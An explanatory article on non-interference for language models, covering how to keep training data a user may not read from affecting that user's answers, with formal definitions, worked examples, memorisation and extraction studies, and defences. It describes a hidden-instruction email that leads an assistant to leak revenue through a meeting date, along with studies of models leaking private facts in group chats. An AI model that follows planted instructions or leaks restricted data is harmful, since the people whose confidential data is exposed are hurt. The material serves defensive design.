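# Non-interference for trained models: keeping restricted training data out of a user's answers

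## The problem, and the idea of non-interference

A system that serves people with different permissions has non-interference if information a person isn't allowed to read has no effect on what that person gets from the system. Computer-security researchers defined the property in 1982, with operating systems and databases in mind. Since 2023, a few groups have applied it to machine-learning models, where the information to keep out of a user's answers is training data the user has no right to read.

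Suppose a company wants a model that suggests code as its engineers type. The suggestions are better if the model has trained on the company's own code, but each engineer may open only some of the company's repositories, depending on team and project. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes the dilemma this creates. Training on every repository may reveal code to engineers who have no permission to read it, but training only on repositories open to everybody produces a worse model. The same problem arises with an assistant that drafts project reports from internal memos, or a question-answering service built on paywalled newspapers.

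A security domain is a part of the training data whose items all carry the same access permissions. In the example, each repository is a domain. An engineer's access policy is the set of domains that engineer may read, and everything outside it is restricted data. Suppose an engineer on the payments team may not read the fraud-detection repository. The company needs to know what it would take for the assistant to serve her without revealing anything about fraud detection.

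### What training does to the data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce text, the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation y₁ … yₙ after a prompt p is therefore a product, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use as the starting point for measuring memorisation:

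q(y₁ … yₙ | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, a particular fifty-token passage comes out about once in 200 attempts. To recite a long passage reliably, a model must give each correct token a probability close to 1, which usually happens because it was trained on the passage.

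The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, of which a large model has billions. Training goes through the data in small batches, adjusting the weights after each one to make its text slightly more probable. A batch from the payments repository and a batch from fraud detection adjust the same weights. No weight belongs to either repository, so nobody can pick out the ones to switch off for a given engineer. Parameters trained on several security domains at once are called shared weights.

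Few companies train a model from scratch. Pre-training produces a general model from a very large corpus, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set, here the company's repositories. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can leave them fixed and train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, which leaves far fewer numbers to train. An adapter trained on every repository blends them as thoroughly as full fine-tuning does, but adapters are small enough that a company can make many of them.

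Perplexity is the usual measure of how much fine-tuning helps. It expresses how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric average probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Tiwari and colleagues measured GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on text from 50 Reddit forums. The version with only public pre-training did consistently worse than the version fine-tuned on forum data. A current model would start from a lower perplexity, so the comparison is better evidence that restricted data helps than of how much it helps.

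A repository server checks permissions whenever somebody opens a file, but the model has no equivalent check inside it. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, point out that training pipelines typically ignore metadata on ownership and access. Even if the assistant's login page correctly identifies the payments engineer, the suggestions she receives still come from weights trained partly on fraud-detection code. Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that a single model fine-tuned on the whole dataset is safe only for users with access to all of the data, if any exist. Offering it to anyone else amounts to declassification, a deliberate decision to let information reach people whom its access record excludes.

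### Evidence that training data comes back out

The blending would matter less if models kept only general habits from their training data. They keep more than that. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation with canaries, made-up strings planted in the training data; attacks from 2021 onward recovered real training examples, a sequence that *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) traces in brief. The 2021 work was on GPT-2. Licences, code and other duplicated text turned up even in samples that the model generated with no prompt, according to Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*

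Larger commercial models have the same weakness despite their safeguards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted long, nearly word-for-word passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models then in service (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026), although most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less. A chatbot that does not recite its training data may still retain it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that chat models tend not to output training data under standard extraction tests, but that further fine-tuning can make them output it again.

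The experiment closest to the company's situation is by Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* They fine-tuned StarCoder2, an open code model, on 20,000 Java files for three passes. Then they gave it 100 tokens from a file and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They ran the same test on the model before fine-tuning, since Java is repetitive and some continuations are easy to guess. The results for the 15-billion-parameter version depend heavily on how often the passage occurred in the fine-tuning data:

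| Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | Reproduced before fine-tuning | Reproduced after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Twice | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| Three times | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than three times | 30.0% | 60.9% |

With 250 tokens of lead-in instead of 100, the figure for the most repeated passages rose to 88.8%. Much of the reproduced text was of little interest. Among passages that occurred three times, the model reproduced 69% of the licence notices and 55% of the data tables, but 39% of the ordinary code. The test also favours the attacker by supplying the true opening of the file. The payments engineer would normally not have the opening of a fraud-detection file, unless she once worked on that team or the two teams copy from a common template. Even so, fine-tuning made about one in twenty of the unique passages newly recoverable, which is a lot for a company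 that expects its access permissions to be enforced.

Models leak less training data in ordinary use than under an attack that prompts them with the start of a training document. Barmina and colleagues checked the output of three open models against their complete training corpora. The longest stretch shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an everyday sentence, compared with 25 to 32 under the attack. Without any prompt, the models reproduced at least as much training text as under the attack in three of four pairings of model and corpus, and most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates.

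Counting copied text can overstate or understate how much a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B, another open model, reproduced ten-token continuations of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24% as often as continuations of passages in it, so a good share of apparent short extractions are just predictable prose. To correct for this, they compare each suspect passage with similar passages from outside the training data. The comparison also reveals memorisation that no user would ever come across by chance. For Llama 3.1 70B, a generation probability as small as 10⁻²⁷ could be enough to distinguish a memorised book passage from one outside the training data. A failed extraction attempt is therefore poor evidence that the model has memorised nothing.

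Code also adds a difficulty, because its value is often in the logic rather than the wording. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) took functions from training data and gave models the opening line and some preceding code. A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on the same inputs. As a control, they used an earlier checkpoint or a related model without the same exposure to the data. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The exposed model wrote a function with a different structure that gave the same result on 80% of the inputs, while the control's version matched on none.

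Across four models, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions came back with the same behaviour but different text. For OLMo-3-32B, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Meeus and colleagues concede that part of the effect may come from better general programming ability, because the exposed models had also trained on other data in the meantime. But the city example is hard to explain that way. A company that screens its assistant's suggestions only for copied lines would miss such a function.

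### The 1982 definition and its two-run form

Each of these studies estimates how much training data leaks. Non-interference requires that none of the restricted data leaks, so it needs a definition of "none" that also covers restructured code and subtler traces. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provides that definition. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see.

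Goguen and Meseguer made this exact by treating a system as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command may change the system's state, and the state determines the output that each user sees. Take any sequence of commands w, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G struck out. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

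output to u after w = output to u after purge(w)

So the system must look to H exactly as it would if G had never used it. In one of their examples, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create, write, modify or delete it do not interfere with a user. The system will then always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever others have done. Similarly, under military secrecy levels, users at a higher level must not interfere with users at a lower one. SRI credits the theory with providing the formal basis for such military policies.

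Goguen and Meseguer excluded some problems from their approach, including that of a user who deduces something secret from information she is entitled to have. The same limit applies to the coding assistant. If the payments engineer is allowed to read a document that describes how fraud detection works, an answer based on that document breaks no rule, and whoever set the document's permissions is at fault.

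For programs there is a second form of the definition, which compares two runs. Divide the program's memory into a low part, which is public, and a high part, which is secret. Run the program from two starting states that agree on the low part and differ in the high part in any way at all. A deterministic program P satisfies non-interference if the low parts still agree when the runs end, for every such pair of starts. In the notation of Tiwari and colleagues, where D =L D′ means that two states have equal low parts:

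if D₁ =L D₁′, and P takes D₁ to D₂ and D₁′ to D₂′, then D₂ =L D₂′

Two one-line programs fail this test for different reasons. The first copies the secret:

`low := high`

Start it once with high = 3 and once with high = 7, with low = 0 both times. The runs end with low = 3 and low = 7, so an observer of the low part reads the secret off directly. This is a direct flow. The second program only branches on the secret:

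`if high > 5 then low := 1 else low := 0`

The program ends with low = 0 and low = 1 from the same two starts. The observer learns whether the secret is above 5, even though the program never copies the secret. This is an indirect flow, and the two-run test detects it as well as the copy. The reverse assignment, `high := low`, passes the test because public information may flow into the secret part.

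An assistant that recites fraud-detection code to the payments engineer resembles the first program. An assistant that writes its own code, but chooses one design over another because the fraud-detection repository uses it, resembles the second. A filter for copied text can catch only the recited code, at best. Under the two-run test, the engineer's suggestions must stay the same whatever the fraud-detection repository contained. A single alternative that changes them refutes a claim of non-interference. Trying some alternatives and finding no change does not establish the claim, because the definition covers all possible alternatives, so a guarantee has to rest on how the system works.

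Tiwari and colleagues applied the idea to trained models in a June 2023 preprint, with training data in place of the program's memory, and designed a language model to satisfy it. Later that year, Wutschitz and colleagues at Microsoft published their own version and used it to compare separately fine-tuned models with retrieval augmentation, which fetches documents at query time and gives them to the model as input instead of training on them.

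## Writing the access policy down: domains, labels and groups of users

An access policy must state exactly which data is restricted for which user before anyone can check that restricted data has no effect on an answer. The two groups that brought non-interference to trained models write their policies in different notations.

Tiwari and colleagues divide the training data D into m domains, d₁ … dₘ. Each user has an access policy a, which is a subset of {1, …, m}. A user with a = {1, 3} may read everything in d₁ and d₃ and nothing else.

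Wutschitz and colleagues start from single items. Every item x carries a label ℓ(x), the set of users who may read it, much like the access control lists that file servers already keep. For a group of users U, the projection D_U contains the items that every member of U may read:

D_U = {x ∈ D : U ⊆ ℓ(x)}

If the group has only one member, D_U is the data that person can access. Labels are closer to the records a company already has, but domains are more convenient for training because an engineer can train a separate set of parameters on each one.

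### From reader lists to domains

Items whose labels list the same readers form one domain. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of files with the same group in their access control lists.

This example has three users and six documents. Priya is the payments engineer, Felix works on fraud detection, and Olga is a contractor on the payments team.

| Document | Readers | Domain |
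|---|---|---|
| 1. Style guide | Priya, Felix, Olga | d₁ |
| 2. Build scripts | Priya, Felix, Olga | d₁ |
| 3. Payments code | Priya, Olga | d₂ |
| 4. Payments tests | Priya, Olga | d₂ |
| 5. Transaction format | Priya, Felix | d₃ |
| 6. Fraud rules | Felix | d₄ |

Priya's policy is {1, 2, 3}, Felix's is {1, 3, 4} and Olga's is {1, 2}. The conversion preserves every user's permissions, since they may read either all of a domain or none of it. It also produces the fewest domains with this property. Any larger domain would contain two documents with different reader lists, so at least one user could read only part of it.

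The number of possible domains grows exponentially with the number of users. Each of n users is either on a reader list or off it, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists, excluding the empty one. With three users there are seven possible lists, of which the example uses four, and with twenty users there are 1,048,575. Similarly, each of m domains is either in a policy or out of it, so there are up to 2ᵐ policies. Tiwari and colleagues used 50 Reddit forums as domains, which allows about 10¹⁵ policies, and tested a random 500 of them.

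A real company would come nowhere near these limits. It can't have more domains than documents, or more single-user policies than users. In *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) write that a small number of reader lists commonly govern most of a company's documents. They give no counts, so a company should count its own distinct lists before choosing a design.

Access lists often name groups, such as a mailing list or a security group, rather than individuals. A company can compare the lists as written or expand the groups into individual names first. Comparing them as written may produce two domains where one would be enough, if two groups have the same members. Expanding them merges those domains, but a new hire who joins only one of the groups then splits the merged domain. Checking a user's access always requires expanding the groups. If a document is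 open to "engineering" and Priya is an engineer, software that looks only for her name will wrongly deny her access.

Some organisations set access by rank or role instead. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares its approach with that of Jayaraman and colleagues, and presents its deeper role hierarchies as a better fit for companies than domains.

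Domains can also express a hierarchy. If users at each level may read data from that level and all lower levels, the policies for three levels are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. A strict ranking of m levels therefore needs only m policies, not 2ᵐ.

Users must also not control the policy. In the formal setup of Tiwari and colleagues, the user supplies both the query and the access policy. That is harmless in a definition, but in a product it would let users choose their own access. In the design of Jayaraman and colleagues, the surrounding system authenticates the user, looks up the permitted domains and attaches them to each query, and the user never sees the set and can't change it.

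### Larger groups can read less

Suppose Priya and Felix share a session with the assistant, and both see every answer. The assistant may use only what both of them may read. In general, for any two groups U and V:

D_{U∪V} = D_U ∩ D_V

An item x is in D_{U∪V} exactly when its label contains everyone in U and everyone in V, which is the same as x being in both D_U and D_V. So D_{U∪V} = D_U ∩ D_V. If a group W contains U, then U ∪ W = W, so D_W = D_U ∩ D_W. This means U may read everything W may read, and adding a person to a group never adds data. In domain notation, a group's policy is the intersection of its members' policies. For Priya and Felix, that is {1, 2, 3} ∩ {1, 3, 4} = {1, 3}.

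| Group | Documents the whole group may read |
|---|---|
| Priya | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Felix | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Olga | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Priya and Felix | 1, 2, 5 |
| Priya and Olga | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Felix and Olga | 1, 2 |
| All three | 1, 2 |

Mathematicians call this arrangement of groups a lattice. Wutschitz and colleagues draw it with single users in the top row, pairs below them, and the group of all users at the bottom. Each step down adds a person, and the data the group may read stays the same or shrinks. When Priya joins Olga, it stays the same, because Priya may already read everything Olga may. When Felix joins Olga, the pair can't read the payments code and tests. The group at the bottom may read only what every user may read.

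For a group with no members, the condition U ⊆ ℓ(x) is true of every item, so D_U is the entire dataset. If software failed to look up the participants and continued with an empty list, it would approve every item. It should treat an empty list as an error.

### Whose permissions count

Often the person who asks isn't the only one who reads the answer. For example, Priya may ask for a draft email to Felix with Olga copied in. Bhatt and colleagues require that everyone involved in the interaction have permission to read any content the assistant uses. For an email, that means the sender and all the recipients, including those copied in. For a shared document, it means everyone with read access. Priya's email may therefore draw only on documents 1 and 2.

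Their main example shows why the sender's permissions aren't enough. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting, and hides an instruction in the message to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and proposes 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the reply. Under the rule, the revenue document never reaches the model, because Bob isn't allowed to read it. The assistant doesn't have to recognise the instruction as malicious, which would be hard because Alice's manager might send the same request for good reasons.

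If Bob works outside the company, he is on none of its reader lists, so no model fine-tuned on internal data is open to both him and Alice. In that case, Bhatt and colleagues have the system fall back on a general public model. This is a serious drawback for anyone who writes to customers all day. It also fits poorly with the purpose of email, which is often to tell people things they couldn't look up themselves.

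Bhatt and colleagues therefore let the assistant use a document closed to Bob if Alice reviews the draft and explicitly consents. If the assistant sends mail without review, it must leave the document out. Such consent is declassification, and approving the finished text isn't enough, as the meeting date shows. Alice needs to know that the draft draws on the revenue document and decide whether Bob may learn something from it.

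A system can also start from an answer's sources and work out who may read it. In the retrieval design of Wutschitz and colleagues, an answer's readers are the people who may read every document used to produce it. Only Priya may read a draft based on the payments code (open to Priya and Olga) and the transaction format (open to Priya and Felix). If the assistant uses only D_U, everyone in U may read every source, so they may all read the answer. The query needs a label too, because text that Priya pastes into her question can appear in the answer.

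A simpler approach is to tell the model who is present and let it decide what to mention. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works with 562 synthetic workplace conversations. In each, an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes on that person's private circumstances, such as a health condition. A colleague then asks a legitimate question, for instance about scheduling, that the assistant could carelessly use the notes to answer. With N recipients and K private facts, the model has N × K decisions to get right about who may learn what, and a single mistake leaks private information.

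In one comparison, the researchers told the model who should not receive the information. They ran each conversation as a group chat and as a private exchange, and another language model judged whether the answer gave the information away. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.22% of private exchanges and 26.71% of group chats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.88% and 23.46%. Six of the seven models leaked more often in group chats; the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked in more than 60% of cases in both settings. The private facts were in the prompt, not in the training data, so the percentages don't carry over to a fine-tuned model. But a model that leaks in about a quarter of group chats, even when told who should not receive the information, is a poor means of enforcing permissions. Ordinary software can intersect the participants' policies with a short calculation before the model runs.

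*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) formally describes an assistant with several users, where an access-control policy determines which parts of the users' separate contexts the assistant receives.

### Errors in the policy

Non-interference is defined relative to a policy, so a system can satisfy it even when the policy is wrong. Suppose an administrator adds Olga to the readers of the fraud rules by mistake. The assistant may now use those rules in her answers. A test that changes the data outside her policy and checks whether her answers change won't catch the mistake, because the policy now includes the rules. The opposite mistake, leaving Olga off the readers of the payments code, only makes her answers worse, so it is safer to leave a user off when in doubt.

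The published experiments give little idea of how common such mistakes are. Tiwari and colleagues treated public forums and public code repositories as if they had restricted readers. Wutschitz and colleagues treated each scientific article as readable only by the people who wrote it. Both sets of labels were correct by construction, unlike those on a company's file server after years of reorganisations. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and leave finding the errors to other tools.

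Someone can also make a label wrong on purpose. Wutschitz and colleagues describe an attacker who quietly gives a victim access to a document full of false information, which the victim's assistant then uses. This leaks no secrets, but it makes the answers unreliable. They suggest adding a second label that records how trustworthy an item is. A user could then restrict the assistant to trusted items, and the same non-interference requirement would keep untrusted items from affecting the answers.

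#### Duplicated facts and loose summaries

Labels apply to documents, but people usually want to protect facts. Suppose the fraud rules flag transfers above €9,000, and a comment in the transaction format mentions the same threshold. Priya may read the comment but not the fraud rules, so the assistant may tell her the number. If the threshold in the fraud rules changed to €5,000 and the comment stayed the same, the assistant would still tell her €9,000. An auditor who finds the figure in her answers therefore can't conclude that the model leaks.

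Once the company has found the duplicate, it can remove the comment or restrict the document that contains it. A paraphrase in a meeting note is harder to detect than an identical file. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that deduplication is imperfect and leaves connections between different users' data.

Summaries cause a similar problem. If Felix summarises the fraud rules and saves the result in a folder open to all three, the summary joins the style guide in d₁, and a model trained on d₁ may use it for anyone. If the summary had inherited its source's label, only Felix could read it. Felix may have meant to share the contents, which would declassify them, or he may not have noticed the folder's permissions. An assistant that writes a summary can record the sources and compute the label from them, but the company usually has no such record for a summary that a person wrote.

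#### Domains that are too coarse or too fine

Companies often draw domains along existing boundaries such as repositories or projects. This is correct only if everyone who may read part of a repository may read all of it. Suppose documents 5 and 6 share a repository and the company makes that repository one domain. Giving Priya access would include the fraud rules, which she isn't allowed to read, but without access she loses the transaction format, which she is entitled to read. To be safe, the company must open a mixed domain only to people who may read everything in it, and fewer people qualify as the domain becomes more mixed.

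Splitting a domain is safe as long as each part keeps the original readers, but it leaves less training text in each part. The Reddit forums that Tiwari and colleagues used as domains ranged from about 19,000 tokens to about 500 million. Their method chooses among experts, which are sets of parameters each trained on a single domain, and it favours those from larger domains because they tend to be better trained. Similar domains are also hard to tell apart. A fair number of the forums could be identified from 128 tokens of text, but a few took as many as 8,000.

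Reader lists can make domains very small even if nobody intends it. In one collection that Wutschitz and colleagues used, only about 1,926 of 39,708 articles had authors with other articles in the collection. For the rest, an assistant limited to the authors' other work would have had nothing to draw on. Tiwari and colleagues consider their own method too resource-intensive for the extreme case of one domain per user with millions of users. They suggest differential privacy instead, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model but doesn't reduce the effect to zero.

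## Stating the property for a model's answers

A policy specifies which data is restricted, but we still need to define "has no effect on the answer" for a trained model. The two-run test compares the memory of a deterministic program, but a language model is trained long before anyone asks it a question, and it can give different answers to the same question. The two groups that brought non-interference to machine learning each wrote a definition that allows for this, and the two definitions treat randomness differently.

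### Datasets that agree on the accessible domains

Tiwari and colleagues compare two datasets, D = {d₁ … dₘ} and D′ = {d′₁ … d′ₘ}. For a policy a, they write D =a D′ if dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every domain j in a. M_D(a, x) is the output after training on D and answering query x under policy a. The system satisfies non-interference with respect to a if, for every query x and every pair of datasets D and D′:

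if D =a D′, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

Priya's policy is {1, 2, 3}. For her, the two datasets have the same style guide, build scripts, payments code and tests, and transaction format. They may differ only in d₄, the fraud rules.

The definition is strict because it covers "every pair of datasets". D′ may contain fraud rules with one digit changed, another company's fraud rules, or no fraud rules at all. It may also contain rules that Felix wrote to send Priya a signal through the assistant. The company trains on only one dataset, so D′ is hypothetical. Because the definition compares datasets, non-interference is a property of the whole procedure from data to answer, and nobody can determine it from a single file of weights.

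Non-interference must hold for every query, so a model's average performance can't establish it. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) studies a related problem, in which one set of weights serves users who are allowed different capabilities, such as knowledge of hazardous biology. It counts a subject as withheld if the model's average accuracy on a declared set of questions is close to guessing. A model could pass that test and still answer one particular question from the withheld knowledge. Non-interference doesn't allow even one such answer, however strangely the user words the question.

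The output M_D(a, x) is a probability distribution over answers, so restricted data must not change the probability of any answer, even slightly, including answers the assistant could have given without that data. Tiwari and colleagues also call their definition termination sensitive, because restricted data must not influence when the answer ends.

Refusals count as answers. Suppose the assistant replies "I can't discuss that" whenever Priya's question matches a passage in the fraud rules. She could ask about transfers above €7,000, €8,000 and €9,000, and learn the threshold from the question that triggers the refusal. A refusal is harmless if it depends only on her policy and her question. In Tiwari and colleagues' design, for instance, a user who names a domain outside her policy gets an error regardless of what that domain contains.

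The definition covers one policy at a time, so a system can satisfy it for Priya and fail it for Olga. A claim about a whole product has to hold for every policy in use. The definition also allows an answer to reveal the number of domains, because both datasets have m domains.

### Random choices during training

Wutschitz and colleagues define the property for a component f that covers both training and answering. It takes a query x, a dataset D and a group of users U. It satisfies non-interference if, for every group U, query x, pair of datasets D and D′, and set of answers S:

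if D_U = D′_U, then Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

S can be any set of answers, such as all answers containing the word "July". If the probabilities match for every S, the two distributions are the same. The datasets here are collections of labelled items, not lists of m domains, so D′ may have more or fewer restricted documents than D. The number of restricted documents therefore must not affect the answers either.

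The probability in this definition comes from random choices in training, such as the starting values of new parameters and the order of the batches. Because of these choices, two runs on the same data produce different weights. Wutschitz and colleagues require only that the distribution over training runs be the same for D and D′, so any two particular models may differ.

The notation of Tiwari and colleagues treats the dataset as if it determined the model, which, taken literally, is too strict for random training. Any dataset agrees with itself, so two runs on the same D would have to give identical distributions, and they usually don't. A workable reading is that the two trained models must match whenever both runs use the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

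If the models match for every seed, they also match on average over seeds, so the fixed-seed version implies the version of Wutschitz and colleagues. The reverse isn't true. Suppose the restricted text gives a launch month, either June or July, and a fair coin toss during training decides whether the model stores that month or the other one. When Priya asks for the launch month, the assistant replies with the stored month. She gets June or July with equal probability, whichever month is in the restricted text, so this query passes the test of Wutschitz and colleagues. But for any fixed coin toss, changing the restricted month changes her answer, so the system fails the fixed-seed version. This example is artificial, but the difference between the two versions matters once a user asks a second question.

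On real hardware, exact equality is hard to observe even when it holds mathematically. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) added private parameters to an open model and left the original parameters unchanged. With the private parameters switched off, the extended model should compute what the original does. When Huang and Singh ran the two models separately, 15 of 100 transcripts differed on one set of tasks and 99 of 100 on another. On a second model, the outputs were identical. They warn that separate batched runs can differ for numerical or scheduling reasons, so a mismatch doesn't by itself prove interference.

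### The answer from accessible data alone

The definition of Wutschitz and colleagues has an equivalent that is easier to use:

f(x, D, U) = f(x, D_U, U)

The equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution. Users get the answers that the same procedure would have produced if it had received only the data they are allowed to read.

To derive this from non-interference, note that removing the restricted items from D leaves D_U, and that removing them a second time changes nothing. D and D_U therefore have the same projection onto U, and non-interference makes their answers equal. For the other direction, suppose the equation holds for every dataset, and take any D and D′ with D_U = D′_U. Then:

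f(x, D, U) = f(x, D_U, U) = f(x, D′_U, U) = f(x, D′, U)

The first and last steps use the equation, and the middle step replaces D_U with the identical D′_U.

A builder can satisfy the equation by giving every step of the procedure access only to D_U. Wutschitz and colleagues use this to show that separately fine-tuned models and retrieval both satisfy non-interference. Restricting every step is difficult because the steps include decisions people make before training starts.

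Bhatt and colleagues' method shows how such a decision can interfere. They give a user a fine-tuned model only if she may read every document in its training set. If an administrator names the readers in advance, the training set consists of every document that all of those readers may read, and the equation holds for each reader. If the administrator names nobody, they suggest choosing the documents and readers that cover the most document-reader pairs.

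With the six example documents, the best choice is to train on documents 1 to 4 for Priya and Olga, which covers eight pairs. Suppose Felix adds five documents that only he may read. He can then read nine documents, which makes nine pairs, so the company would train its model for Felix alone. Priya would fall back to the public model, and her answers would change even though the documents she may read have not. She would learn only that someone else has more documents, not what they contain. Few companies would mind this, but it violates strict non-interference.

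Tuning raises the same issue. If engineers choose the learning rate by trying several values on the whole dataset, restricted data has influenced Priya's model even if her training set contains none of it. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, study a guarantee that permits limited leakage, but leave out the leakage from tuning "for simplicity". Someone judging a product should ask how the company tuned it.

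The public model the company starts from is also part of f, and it stays the same when D changes. If a copy of the fraud rules leaked onto the web and ended up in that model's pre-training data, the assistant could recite them to Priya without violating the definition. A claim of non-interference should therefore state which data D includes.

### A model that counts words

A model simple enough to calculate by hand illustrates a violation. It predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same phrase in its training text. Suppose the phrase is "the launch is in". In the text Priya is allowed to read, "June" and "July" each follow it twice. In the restricted text, "July" follows it six times.

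A model trained on all the text gives "July" a probability of 8/10 = 0.8. If the restricted text had contained "June" six times instead, that probability would be 2/10 = 0.2. A model trained only on the accessible text gives "July" a probability of 2/4 = 0.5 in both cases.

| Restricted text | Probability of "July", all text pooled | Probability of "July", accessible text only |
|---|---|---|
| "July" six times | 0.8 | 0.5 |
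| "June" six times | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two rows are datasets that differ only in text Priya may not read. The pooled model gives different distributions for them, so it violates non-interference. The model of the accessible text passes this and every other such comparison because its counts never include restricted text.

Priya can exploit the pooled model without seeing its probabilities. Suppose she knows that the restricted text gives one of two months, and considers both equally likely. If she asks once and believes the answer, she is right 80% of the time. If she asks repeatedly and takes the majority answer, she is right 94% of the time with five questions and 99% with eleven. If the service displays token probabilities, she can identify the month with one question.

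More accessible text makes the leak smaller but doesn't remove it. With 200 accessible occurrences of each month and the same six restricted ones, the pooled probability of "July" is 206/406, or about 0.507, in one case and 200/406, or about 0.493, in the other. No reader would notice the difference in a handful of answers, but a script that asked the question roughly 12,400 times and took the majority answer would still identify the right month 95% of the time.

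The model trained only on text Priya can access leaves her confidence at 50% however often she asks. It is also less useful, because if the launch is in July, the pooled model usually gets it right while this one can only guess.

### Attacks on restricted data

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes a common way to test what a model reveals. Given a model and a record, the attacker tries to determine whether the record was in the training data. The attacker trains a second model to distinguish the target's behavior on its training inputs from its behavior on inputs it has never seen. Dwork and Feldman (2018) note in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* that such attacks worked against Amazon's and Google's prediction services without access to the models' weights.

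Non-interference makes the attack useless against restricted records. Let D contain a particular fraud rule and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Priya isn't allowed to read the rule, so the two datasets agree on her accessible data, and she sees the same distribution of answers from both. If her attack responds "in the training data" with probability p when the rule is present, it gives that response with the same probability when the rule is absent. When both cases are equally likely, the attack is right with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. The same argument applies to any other guess about restricted data. The assistant's answers give Priya no reason to change her beliefs about the fraud rules beyond what her accessible documents already support.

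#### Many questions to the same model

An attacker will usually ask several questions, and may choose each one based on the previous answers. Under the fixed-seed version of non-interference, this doesn't help. The first answer has the same distribution for D and D′. The second question depends only on the first answer and the attacker's own choices, so the question and its answer also have the same distribution for both. The same argument applies to any number of questions, provided the software draws each answer without consulting restricted data.

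Methods that let each answer leak a little must count the answers. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes an inference budget for such methods, which limits how many predictions a user can get. In one method that van der Maaten and Hannun test, the noise added to each prediction grows in proportion to the budget. Strict non-interference needs no budget because no answer leaks anything about the restricted data.

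The version that averages over training runs needs more care, because two queries can each satisfy it and together reveal the secret. In the coin example, suppose the assistant also answers a second question by giving the result of the coin toss. Heads and tails are equally likely whatever the restricted text contains, so this query passes on its own, as the first one did. But Priya can ask the same trained model both questions. From the coin result she learns whether training swapped the month, and she can then work out the real month from the stored one.

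In their work on differential privacy, Dwork and Feldman define these cases separately, with one definition for a single answer and another for the entire exchange of queries and answers. A claim of non-interference should likewise either hold for each fixed seed, or treat the whole session as one output and require the distribution of sessions to be the same for D and D′.

#### Users who compare answers

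Two users can also ask separately and share their answers. A shared session gives Priya and Olga only what both may read, but by pooling separate answers they can use everything that at least one of them may read. Vanagas and colleagues make the same distinction. In their system, a user under several restrictions is subject to all of them, while users who pool their outputs have the combined access of all members, and the system has to be secure against that combined access.

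Suppose D and D′ agree on everything in the union of D_U and D_V, where U is Priya and V is Olga. Then D_U = D′_U and D_V = D′_V, so the distribution of each woman's answers stays the same. Together they can read documents 1 to 5, so they learn nothing about document 6, the fraud rules, by comparing answers. Priya and Felix can read all six documents between them, so no document is restricted for them as a pair.

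This argument covers each woman's answers separately. Extending it to both women's answers together requires an assumption about training randomness. If Priya's assistant reveals the coin toss and Olga's reveals the stored month, each assistant satisfies the averaged definition, but the two women can combine their answers to recover the restricted month. Vanagas and colleagues mention that non-interference and similar properties are notorious for failing when systems are combined, a problem they trace to work from 1988.

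Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that the answers depend only on accessible data for each fixed outcome of the random choices, in which case Priya's and Olga's models can safely share a seed. The second is that the company trains the two systems with independent random choices and each system satisfies non-interference over whole sessions.

The first condition can fail through an ordinary programming shortcut. Suppose a script trains a separate set of parameters for each domain in turn and takes all its random numbers from a single stream. If it trains on the fraud rules first, a longer set of rules uses up more random numbers, so training on the payments code starts later in the stream. With a fixed seed, which engineers often use to make results reproducible, Priya's payments parameters now depend on the length of the fraud rules. Giving each domain its own seed and stream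 removes this dependence.

### What the property leaves open

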